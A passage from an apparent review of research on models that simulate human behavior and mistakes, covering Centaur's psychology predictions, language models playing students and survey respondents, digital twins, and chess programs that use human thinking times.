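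The new domain was logical reasoning, with questions modeled on the American law school admission test. Centaur clearly improved on Llama, but both scored poorly. Questions on the real test have five options, and assigning equal probability to each scores 1.61. If the experiment used the same format, Centaur did no better than that. Its improvement over Llama might then come from being less confident in wrong predictions rather than from predicting which wrong answers attract people. Binz and colleagues also report good results on six other unfamiliar kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

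### Removing the task

In many experiments, a person who has just pressed J several times will probably press J again. A model could use such patterns to predict choices without using any information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested this by separating information about the task from the record of earlier choices. In some experiments, Centaur predicted better than the specialized models even without a description of the task. In others, it predicted worse than those models when the earlier choices were removed.

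Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one, people learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens. Liu and Ding changed the transcripts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the account of each trial. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks.
- They removed everything except the keys people had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialized models on two tasks.
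- They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. Centaur mostly ignored the order, and again beat the specialized models on all four tasks.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. The second test is good evidence that it uses such cues, at least in two tasks. The third is weaker evidence because the altered transcript still showed a participant looking at trees and pressing different keys, so anyone trying to predict that participant should also have ignored the instruction. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original transcripts than with any of the altered ones, so it was using at least some of the missing information.

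Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, carried out a much broader test, on 27 experiments. They did not use Centaur itself but eight smaller models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on Psych-101 in a similar way. They measured how much of each model's advantage over an even guess survived when they removed information:

retention = (ln k − loss with altered transcript) / (ln k − loss with full transcript)

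Here k is the number of options, and an even guess has a log loss of ln k. With two options, that is 0.69. If a model scores 0.44 with the full transcript and 0.57 with an altered one, its retention is 0.12/0.25, or about half.

| What the model could read | Average retention |
| --- | --- |
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices, with what people saw and the feedback replaced by vague phrases | −0.12 |
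| Choices alone, with a list of the possible responses | −0.26 |

In the third row, Oh and Gobet kept the wording of each trial but replaced details with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". Replacing the details caused 75.7 percent of the total loss, while removing the instructions caused only 12.5 percent. So across these experiments, the models depended mostly on what participants saw and the feedback they got, and the earlier choices alone were not enough.

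This is evidence against the claim that Centaur-style models get most of their accuracy from repeated choices, but it is weaker than the scores make it look. A model that only lacked information could score zero by giving every option the same probability. These models scored below zero, so they made confident predictions that were wrong. The vague phrases were unlike anything in their training, and may have disrupted their predictions as well as removing information. A cleaner test would be to train new models on the choices alone and see how well they predict.

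The results are also compatible with the earlier ones, because a model can use a shortcut where one exists and use the details elsewhere. Liu and Ding likewise found that instructions matter little, and Oh and Gobet accept that a model can predict fairly well from choices alone in the two tasks where Xie and Zhu found this.

Results from Oh and Gobet, who shuffled the order of earlier trials, fit this explanation. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects. Each set was independent of the others, and shuffling the earlier trials barely changed the models' predictions. In another, people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. Shuffling the trials changed the predictions in that experiment, as it should.

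Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, found something similar with Centaur itself. They used nine studies in which programmers read code and, for example, worked out what it would print. Some of the code came from research on patterns that programmers often misread. Centaur's predictions were closer to the programmers' answers than Llama's. Centaur also relied less on earlier responses and benefited more from information about the task, the opposite of what we would expect if fine-tuning had mainly taught it a shortcut.

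### Familiar and unfamiliar experiments

Oh and Gobet found that model size hardly matters for familiar experiments. Their eight models had log losses between 0.509 and 0.537 on new people in Psych-101 experiments, a range of only 0.028 nats, while fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.188. A copy of Centaur that they trained for comparison scored 0.524, no better than much smaller models.

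They then tested the models on 18 experiments from Psych-201, a larger collection with 208,021 participants. The losses now ran from 0.788 to 1.033, a range of 0.244 nats, and larger models did clearly better. All 14 models in the full study had beaten the best model without fine-tuning on familiar experiments. On the new ones, only three did. For an experiment unlike any in the training data, a larger general-purpose language model may therefore be a better choice than a small one trained on psychology. (It should probably not be a chatbot, since *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which introduced Psych-201, found that the later stages of training make models worse at predicting people.)

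Oh and Gobet take the narrow range on familiar experiments as a sign that the models have almost reached the noise ceiling. Each doubling of the training data also brought a smaller gain, as one would expect near a ceiling. But all the models were trained on the same records by the same method, so they could share a limit that another method would overcome. If the models are near the ceiling, psychologists could use even a small one to estimate how far a theory of one of those experiments falls short.

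### One person across several tasks

Some of what looks like noise in one experiment might be predictable from how the same person behaves in another. Psych-101 can't be used to test this because it doesn't link a participant's behavior across experiments, so Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected new data for *Cross-Centaur*. The public version covers 591 people and 261,551 decisions in 12 tasks, with six tasks assigned to each person. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on Psych-101, then trained it further to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's record in another.

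They also gave the model a stranger's record, or no record, to check that it was using facts about the individual. The table shows the log loss for people who were not in the training data.

| Task to predict | Same person's record | Stranger's record | No record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from rewards | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Weighing risks and delays | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Learning categories and estimating values | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
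| Sharing and cooperating | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

The person's record improved predictions in every group of tasks. It helped most in tasks about risk and sharing, where people differ in what they want, and least in tasks about categories and estimates, where there is usually a right answer. This suggests the model learned more about people's preferences than about their characteristic errors. The gains are small partly because the model could also see the person's earlier choices in the task it was predicting.

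When Asano and colleagues left a task out of training, the gains shrank. For one choice between gambles, Cross-Centaur did slightly worse than the model trained only on Psych-101 (0.520 against 0.505). It also predicted too little variation in how well people did at a simple learning task, so it would underestimate how many people do very badly. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a newer model, Chiron, designed partly to avoid this loss of variation. Its training combines questionnaires, individual behavior and the results of whole experiments.

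### Running the model on its own

All the scores so far measure how well a model predicts a person's next response when given their actual previous responses. Such scores can hide serious faults. Suppose someone chooses one slot machine 55 times and then, after its payouts drop, switches to another for the remaining 45 choices. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice gets 98 of the last 99 choices right, but it would never switch if it played the game by itself.

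Researchers can check for this by feeding a model its own choices instead of a person's. Binz and colleagues did so for three experiments and found that Centaur behaved much like people. In one, the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one free choice left or six. Centaur won about as much as people did and showed a similar tendency to try the machine that had been played less.

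Namazova and colleagues looked at the horizon task in more detail and reached a different conclusion. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this difference, even though it had trained on the task. Both results can be true, because a model can match people's total earnings and roughly match how much they explore without exploring at the same times.

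In another test, one of two options paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. People and animals typically switch within several trials. In some runs, Centaur never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama adapted better, although it was worse at predicting the next choice. (The choices both models had to predict came from a simple simulated learner, not from people.)

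The third test comes closest to predicting mistakes. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people work out whether to sort cards by color, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. They sometimes keep using the old rule or lose track of the right one. Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, made both kinds of error far more often than people do. A model built for the test was better than Centaur at predicting people's choices and at reproducing their behavior.

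As with the Hanabi imitator, a flaw that barely affects the accuracy of single predictions can do much more harm when the model runs on its own.

Centaur can also make too few mistakes. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that it lacks the most basic limits of human thinking and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. A news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025) gives two examples from their tests. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and it would respond in one millisecond if the prompt called for it. (*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more philosophical objection that Centaur models behavior without cognition.)

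The digits remain in Centaur's input, so it doesn't have to remember them as a person would. With enough examples, it could learn that people forget long lists, but nothing in its design makes it forget. Memories in the ACT-R models of slips fade by design, so these models would predict forgetting even for a list longer than any that researchers had tested. Users could therefore consult a short list of known human limits to see when a model like Centaur is likely to be wrong.

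Models like Centaur are most reliable at predicting a new person's next error in a familiar experiment, given a record of that person's earlier responses. Even then, nearly all the published scores average over every response, so they don't measure how well the models predict mistakes. A psychologist planning a new experiment needs more than this, because there are no earlier responses to work from and the errors may come from a cognitive limit that doesn't appear in the training data.

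## Language models asked to play fallible people

Centaur learned from records of real choices, but most people who want a simulated person ask a chatbot to play one. A trainee teacher might practice with a chatbot playing a nine-year-old who can't borrow when subtracting, and a market researcher might have one answer a survey as a retired nurse. This works only if the chatbot makes roughly the same mistakes, or gives roughly the same opinions, as the real person would.

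Suppose ten pupils take a test of ten subtraction problems. Six get everything right. The other four always subtract the smaller digit from the larger, so they miss all five problems that need borrowing, and the class makes 20 errors. A simulated class could make too few errors, for example if all ten pupils got full marks. It could make 20 errors but different ones, such as answering 52 − 17 with 36 where the real pupils write 45. Or its pupils could be too similar. If each made two of the real errors, the total would still be 20, but a teacher couldn't tell who needs help with borrowing.

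### Simulated experiments

Every chatbot starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next word in a large collection of text, most of it written by people. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and give correct, helpful answers, which is called post-training. The two kinds of training conflict wherever people tend to be wrong. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, though the answer is 5. A base model that predicts people well should give "10 cents" a high probability, while post-training rewards "5 cents".

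People who answer this puzzle without stopping to think mostly give the same wrong answer. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) therefore argues that a simulated population without such errors is less faithful, even though its answers are better.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai noticed early that language models simulating people can make too few errors. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), they had six models simulate people answering general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. With one of the models, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions. In real crowds, the median guess is often close, but most individual guesses are not. When Francis Galton analyzed 787 guesses at the weight of an ox in 1907, the median was off by 9 pounds, while the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. Aher and colleagues called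 the models' excessive accuracy "hyper-accuracy distortion" and found that it got worse as models became larger and had more post-training.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues compared models such as GPT-4o with a large dataset of human decisions. The models were inaccurate both at simulating people and at predicting their choices. A model that assumes people are more rational than they are might expect most of them to choose a coin toss for $100 over a certain $40, because the toss pays $50 on average.

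Results for newer models are more mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments from psychology and economics that were designed to reveal human biases. Larger, more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs, such as judging how likely something is. Preferences are mostly a matter of taste, whereas beliefs can be wrong, so these models seem to match people's tastes better while making fewer of their mistakes. But these experiments mainly tested how models answer by default, and a model told to play a particular person might answer differently.

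The broadest evidence comes from Psych-201, the successor to Centaur's training data, which contains 25.9 million responses from hundreds of experiments on subjects from gambling to judging whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* compared base models from three families with their post-trained versions on how well they predicted participants' responses. The base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison. The average difference in log loss was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, with the largest differences in experiments on language and reasoning.

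These effects are small but growing. In the Qwen family, training models to follow instructions made them less human-like by 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the most human-like version of a new model is increasingly the base model, which most users never see.

Post-training may make models too confident, but that can't be the only reason post-trained models predict human responses worse. A model that put nearly all its probability on the most common response would have a high log loss because it ignored the variation between people, but its top choice would still be right as often as before, or more often. The researchers found that post-trained models also chose the human response less often.

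Further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. Centaur improved on its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations in new experiments from Psych-201. When further training does make a model less human-like, the cause is probably that it rewards correct answers.

### Simulated students

Models that play students also make too few errors. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models simulated Norwegian fifth-graders taking a reading test. The real pupils averaged 68.7 percent, while the strongest models scored nearly 98 percent. Random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores more closely than the models did, but it is still a poor simulation because a guesser misses easy questions as often as hard ones.

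Telling a language model to answer as a weaker student does little to make it perform like one. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) tested 11 models on 489 questions from a US national assessment for grades 4, 8 and 12. Instructions to perform at a given grade level changed the scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil across subjects and grades. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), prompted models answered SAT algebra questions as students with different strengths and gaps. The models' scores stayed within 14 percentage points of the ceiling for every profile.

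This is a practical problem for test designers who want to use simulated students to find out how hard a question is. If nearly all the simulated students get a question right, their answers show little about how real students will do. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national test with 1,031 questions. Asking models to rate difficulty directly has not worked well either. According to The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*, GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with real difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. Combining 14 models raised the correlation to 0.66.

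Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call the underlying problem the competence paradox. Developers train a model to be broadly capable, and users then ask it to behave as if it knew only part of a subject, but it can't forget the rest on request. Yuan and colleagues argue that designers should specify what the simulated student knows, where the errors come from and how instruction changes them. A simulated pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger should make that mistake on every problem that requires borrowing, get the other problems right, and not start borrowing just because the teacher asks a question.

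One remedy is to use a less capable model. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found that models that were worse at mathematics often simulated struggling students better. *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students* (Que, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns different models to students of different ability. This can bring the number of errors closer to the number real students make, but a small model may get questions wrong for reasons unrelated to why children do.

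Another approach is to have a separate program, rather than the language model, decide whether the student gets each question right. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* does this with a random draw based on a profile of what the student has mastered, so accuracy follows the profile. But another method in the same study had almost the same error rate and put the errors in different places, which the researchers discovered only by measuring where errors fell. A simulation can therefore produce the right number of errors without producing the right ones.

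Simulated students also tend to lose their limitations during a conversation. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (*Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, 2026) studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated students, all selected because the student had departed from its assigned profile at least once. In a subtraction lesson, 66.9 percent of the departures involved knowledge or methods the student wasn't supposed to have. In about another 12.4 percent, the student recognized its own misconception or learned something when its profile ruled that out.

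Xu and colleagues then tested five model setups on teachers' remarks that had led to such departures. GPT-5.3, the model that had played the pupils, departed from the subtraction profile again 61.7 percent of the time when given the remark alone and 88.3 percent when also given the earlier conversation. In a science lesson, the rates were 21.6 and 37.3 percent. Testing with isolated questions would therefore make a simulated pupil look more reliable than it is. More capable models generally did better, but making GPT-5.5 reason for longer slightly increased its departures in conversations. Because GPT-5.3 had already departed from its profile in all these cases, the figures don't show how often departures happen in ordinary lessons, and they may make the other models look better by comparison.

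More capable models did better here, even though weaker models are often better at simulating struggling students. This is probably because Xu and colleagues' pupils had detailed profiles, and a more capable model can follow a description of a misconception more closely. A model told only to be a weak student has to choose its own mistakes.

### Learning to make a particular mistake

BUGGY could exactly reproduce a child's subtraction errors because a researcher had written each bug as a program. A language model usually gets a description of the mistaken belief in words and has to work out what answer that belief leads to. For example, a pupil who thinks the range of a set of numbers is its largest number would say that the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 17, rather than 27.

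Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, tested this with multiple-choice mathematics questions whose wrong options teachers had matched to misconceptions. The table shows how often each model answered the questions correctly, and how often it picked the matching wrong option when told a misconception.

| Model | Solved correctly | Picked the answer that fits the misconception |
| --- | --- | --- |
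| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 69.4% | 40.8% |
| The same model after extra training | Not reported | 44.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |

Each question had three wrong options, so picking one of them at random would score 33 percent. The smaller models scored not much higher. The models that were better at solving problems were mostly better at producing specified mistakes too, which fits the explanation of Xu and colleagues' results.

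The extra training used errors generated by a model, not errors made by people. The model proposed a wrong answer to a question, such as 17 for the range, inferred a misconception that could explain it, and simulated a student with that misconception. If the simulated student also answered 17, the misconception probably explained the mistake, and the example got more weight in training. Ross and Andreas removed examples in which the simulated student got the question right. They trained one model to simulate students and another to infer misconceptions, used both to generate new examples, and repeated this for four rounds.

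The training raised accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. The check for matching answers helped more with writing wrong options, raising the share that matched the teachers' options from 22.6 to 37.1 percent. But a model that trains on its own examples can only refine its existing picture of how pupils go wrong. The teachers' options also list plausible errors without recording how often pupils make each one, so even a perfect score would not mean that the model had the right error distribution.

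*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested whether simulated misconceptions persist after a teacher's feedback. In one example, a pupil calculates 182 − 125 as 63 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. An explanation of borrowing should help this pupil find the right answer, 57, but advice about an unrelated misconception or being told only that the answer is wrong should not.

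The models usually corrected themselves whatever the teacher said. On a set of arithmetic problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 switched to the right answer 91 percent of the time after relevant feedback, 89 percent after feedback on a different misconception, and 73 percent when told only that it was wrong. For a small Qwen model, the figures were 94, 93 and 92 percent. Do and colleagues scored each model by subtracting the average of the last two rates from the rate after relevant feedback, which gave 0.10 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen.

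This was a hard test, because the prompt gave the model the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. Real pupils also sometimes find a mistake when told only that they made one, so a perfect score of 1 may not be realistic. Fine-tuning on examples of the desired behavior raised the score by as much as 0.56, so models can learn to hold on to a misconception. But another language model had written the examples to fit the researchers' idea of how a pupil should respond.

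There is evidence that language models prompted to act as students differ from real students in both how often they are right and which errors they make. Training on real wrong answers avoids this problem. *StudentSim* (2026) responds to that evidence by training each simulator on one learner's records and scoring it on other records from the same learner. Much more of the evidence on this kind of training comes from psychology experiments than from classrooms. Oh and Gobet found that in psychology, the training helps mainly with experiments like those in the training data.

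A single simulated error can already be very convincing. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, experts examined 401 real and generated programming errors without knowing where each came from. The researchers concluded that the generated errors were functionally indistinguishable from students' own. On problems that students struggled with more, the generated errors were more varied but less student-like. Generated errors can provide realistic examples for a lesson, but predicting how many students will make each error also requires getting the frequencies right.

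### Opinions and digital twins

Surveys record opinions rather than mistakes, but they are useful for studying variety because researchers know how real people's answers are distributed. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, used 59 questions about the economy from a US survey. They asked models either to answer as individual people, whose answers the researchers then added up, or to estimate what percentage of people chose each option. They did this for the whole public and for six groups, such as Republicans and people with high incomes.

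The table gives the average error, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated and real results to match.

| Model | Answering as individuals | Estimating percentages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not tested | 0.142 |
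| Equal split between the options | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The base models were much better at playing individuals, but the post-trained models were usually better at estimating percentages, although a pair of smaller models was an exception. So post-training hadn't removed the information about how opinions vary. The post-trained models failed to use it when they answered as one person at a time.

Despite their advantage, the base models barely beat the equal split, if at all. They did clearly better on a measure that gives partial credit for answers near the right one, such as "somewhat agree" instead of "strongly agree". They also reproduced the pattern of differences between groups, but made those differences about 30 percent too small. The post-trained models made them about twice their real size, so a simulated Republican and a simulated Democrat disagreed too much.

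Within each group, the post-trained models' replies were too alike. By one measure of wording, they were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' replies were, even when the models were set to choose words more randomly. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training gives a model one main character, the helpful assistant, and that this assistant is still the one speaking when a chatbot plays a Republican. They acknowledge the simpler possibility that post-training just makes all outputs less varied.

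A model can predict the average answer well and still misjudge how much people disagree. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model predicted the results of 22 survey questions. Its ranking of the questions by average answer correlated at 0.71 with the real ranking, but its ranking by how much answers varied correlated at only 0.31. Using the variation from the most similar question in the previous year's survey did better, at 0.43.

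*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that efforts to predict individuals better can make this problem worse. Suppose 60 percent of people answer yes to a question and nothing is known about who they are. A model that answers yes for everyone will be right 60 percent of the time, while one that answers yes for a random 60 percent of them will be right only 52 percent of the time. The first model agrees with more individuals but simulates a population in which everyone says yes. The same thing happens when a chess model always plays the most likely move.

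Digital twins are simulations of particular people, based on interviews or earlier surveys. The best-known study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), simulated about 1,000 people. The twins matched people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers when retaking the survey two weeks later.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) shows why researchers can't take a high score like this as evidence that a model has captured anyone in particular. Suppose most people rate a product between 60 and 80 out of 100. A twin that always answers 70 will usually be close, without using any information about the person. In four datasets of simulated answers, predicting each person's answer with the average of other people's answers to the same question was more accurate than using the language model,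 by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This is a demanding comparison, since nobody has that average for a new question.

Ahn and colleagues therefore examined how far each person's answer differed from the average. The models accounted for between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of this variation. Much of the rest might have been noise, so they turned to a dataset where about 2,000 people had answered some of the same questions twice. About 61 percent of the variation was stable, so a perfect predictor could have explained that much, while the model explained 5.3 percent.

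Of the 61 points of stable variation, 55 came from people giving unusual answers to some questions but not others. The other 6 came from some people giving higher answers than others to nearly everything. A general description of a person can't reveal most of the question-specific differences.

Giving the model more information about a person helps a little. In one dataset, a model with no description of the people explained 0.1 percent of the differences between them. That rose to 2.2 percent with their demographics and 4.4 percent with their full survey records. The benefit seems to depend on the subject. In the dataset with repeated answers, the model picked up far more of people's quirks on questions about which policies they supported than on other questions. That may explain why *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* found almost no benefit from giving models a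 participant's age, education and other details. Most Psych-201 experiments are about learning, reasoning and choice, where a person's politics and background probably say little about the next response.

Fine-tuning digital twins on real answers can restore variety without making them better at predicting individuals' answers. In one dataset, fine-tuning raised the variation in GPT-4.1's answers to a typical question from 63 to 93 percent of the variation in people's answers, but afterward the model explained less than half as much of people's question-specific quirks as it had before. People's own earlier answers to the same questions predicted 58 percent of these quirks, compared with about 10 percent for a language model. But getting those earlier answers requires asking the person, which some researchers want digital twins to help them avoid.

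## Thinking time and intermediate steps as evidence of process

Researchers mostly judge the models described so far by the choices they predict, but two models can predict the same choices and differ on how people make them. For example, two models of a child doing simple addition might give the same answers, right and wrong, at the same rates. In one, the child recalls the answer. In the other, the child counts up from the larger number, so 9 + 8 takes eight steps and 9 + 2 takes two. The time the child takes to answer might show which model is right, because only the counting model predicts that 9 + 8 must take much longer.

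### Evidence accumulation

Psychologists often model a quick choice between two options as a gradual accumulation of evidence. In the simplest version, a running total starts at zero and drifts toward the better option at an average rate v, with random noise added all the time. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold, which is +a for the better option and −a for the worse one. If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, then

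P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

mean time = (a/v) · tanh(va)

The first formula is the noisy-rational rule for two options, with 2va in place of β times the difference in value. The second makes a prediction that the noisy-rational rule doesn't.

| Strength of evidence (v) | Threshold (a) | Correct choices | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.9 seconds |
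| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.9 seconds |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.0 seconds |

Raising the threshold makes a person slower and more accurate, an effect called the speed-accuracy trade-off. The first and last rows have the same accuracy, but their times differ by a factor of four. Someone who saw only the choices couldn't distinguish a hasty person with an easy problem from a careful person with a hard one.

Choosing a chess move is more complicated than this, but the model helps explain two chess findings that seem to conflict. Players with more time for the whole game tend to make better moves, yet Anderson and colleagues found more errors in moves that took longer. Extra time lets a player set a higher threshold, which improves accuracy. A hard position provides weaker evidence, which makes the player both slower and less accurate. A long think can therefore mean either that the player was being careful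 or that the position was hard.

### When chess players stop to think

If people use their time sensibly, they should think longest where further thought is most likely to improve the move. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 12 million Lichess games. They measured the benefit of thinking as the gain in winning chances from playing the best move found by a deep Stockfish search instead of the best move found by a one-move search.

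Players took longer where the benefit was larger, in all 11 time limits studied. When the benefit rose from zero to 40 percentage points, the average move took about 0.7 seconds longer in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games. The relationship was stronger among higher-rated players, although the correlation within one player's game was only about 0.1 to 0.2.

A player can't know the benefit of thinking before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated how much a player might expect to gain, given how far a deeper search tends to change the values of the moves. This estimate predicted thinking times better, and players slowed down in uncertain positions even when their first choice was already best. The finding supports the resource-rational account of when people think but leaves open how they recognize such positions. They may rely on simple cues, such as how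 many pieces are under attack.

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) used human thinking times to control a chess program called Allie. Its network learned from 91 million fast Lichess games to predict the next move, how many seconds the player would take and the result of the game. The predicted times correlated with the real ones at 0.697 but tended to be too short.

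Allie then runs a tree search, exploring more lines of play where it predicts that a human would think longer. It explores an average of 50 lines per move. In an online trial of 7,483 games against 2,412 people, Zhang and colleagues compared this version with one that always explored 50 lines and one that did no search. Each version was designed to match its opponent's level.

| Version of Allie | Average gap from opponents' strength | Strength against 2500-rated players | Human moves matched |
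| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 127 Elo | 2136 | 55.7% |
| Fixed search | 80 Elo | 2318 | 55.9% |
| Search in proportion to predicted human time | 49 Elo | 2528 | 55.9% |

The two versions with search searched the same amount on average, so the improvement from 80 to 49 came from using search in different positions. Most of the benefit was against strong players. Against players rated around 1100, Allie played at 1196 with adaptive search and at 1134 without search, which was closer to their level.

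Human-like timing brought Allie's playing strength closer to that of humans but did not make its moves match theirs any better. The trial also did not test a version that used another rule to decide when to search longer, such as when the network's uncertainty about the best move was high. Such a rule might have worked equally well, so the result is weak evidence that Allie's search resembles human thought.

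### Blunders in time trouble

Allie's network receives the time limit for the game but not how much time a player has left. The Maia models can't learn from time trouble either, because their training data leave out the rest of a game once a player has less than 30 seconds. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, added clock information to a network of the same design as Maia-3. Their model receives the time limit, both players' remaining time and the time spent on each of the last eight moves. They also trained an otherwise identical model without this information.

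Adding clock information raised move-matching accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points overall, but by 2.5 points when players had less than 5 percent of their starting time left. Kumar S found a 2.4-point gain from adding it to Otter, which predicts moves in slower games.

Dziwniel and Lu then looked at blunders in the positions with less than 5 percent of the time left. They drew each model's moves at random from its predicted probabilities, because the most likely move is rarely a blunder. They also gave the clock-aware model the same boards with false information that the players had plenty of time and had been moving at a comfortable pace.

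| Who chose the moves | Blunder rate |
| --- | --- |
| The human players | 11.6% |
| Clock-aware model with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Twin without clock information | 9.5% |
| Clock-aware model with a false, comfortable clock | 9.0% |

The boards are identical in every row, so the drop from 11.4 to 9.0 percent comes entirely from the information about time. If the model is right about people, ample time would have prevented about a fifth of the blunders in these positions. That would fit Anderson and colleagues' finding that the difficulty of a position predicts errors much better than the time left does.

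This experiment tested a model, though, and didn't give the human players extra time. In the training games, players who are short of time may differ in other ways, such as having struggled for several moves or lost concentration. The model could attribute the effects of these differences to the clock. A stronger test would randomly give some players an extra minute in the same positions. The four rates also measure only how often the models blunder, so the clock-aware model could match the human rate while making some different blunders.

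### A predicted time is an output

The clock-aware model also predicts how long a player will think. In the positions with the least time left, people took 1.2 seconds per move on average, while the model predicted 1.3 seconds and its twin predicted 3.1. The clock-aware model makes a separate prediction for each legal move, so it can predict a short time for recapturing a piece and a longer time for a risky sacrifice. Using the move the person actually played gave an average error of 2.33 seconds, compared with 3.75 seconds for a version that ignored the moves.

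The network predicts thinking time well, but it does the same amount of computation whether it predicts one second or sixty. In the accumulation model, by contrast, the predicted time is how long the process runs before it reaches a threshold. Allie is an intermediate case. Its predicted time controls how long it searches, but the network sets that time before the search begins, while a person can stop early after finding a good move or continue after finding a problem.

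The same distinction explains how critics could get Centaur to respond in one millisecond, as O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science*. Centaur predicts response times as text, just as it predicts choices. The result is a serious objection to treating Centaur as a model of how people reach a decision, but a weaker objection to using it to predict which option they choose.

A process model can rule out such a response. In ACT-R, the framework behind many models of slips, the time to recall a memory is proportional to exp(−A), where A is the memory's activation. When a goal's activation falls from 2.30 to 0.14, as in the earlier example of a 75-second distraction, recall takes almost nine times as long and is also more likely to fail. Activation determines both the error and the delay, so measuring the delay tests the explanation for the error.

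### Reasoning length and human response time

Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and they take longer over some problems than others. Researchers can measure the length of this text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) compared these lengths with human response times on seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to visual puzzles. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the main results for DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The correlation between length and response time averaged 0.57 within a single task and was 0.97 between the averages for whole tasks.

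The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on seven pairs of averages. Any system that writes little for simple sums and a lot for puzzles would score well. The correlation within tasks is a harder test, but question length could explain some of it, since longer questions take people longer to read and may also lead models to write more.

In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), 120 people read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. After controlling for question length, the correlation between the number of tokens a model used and the time people took ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which was not specially trained to reason but was told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20. The difference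 between it and DeepSeek-R1 was not statistically significant.

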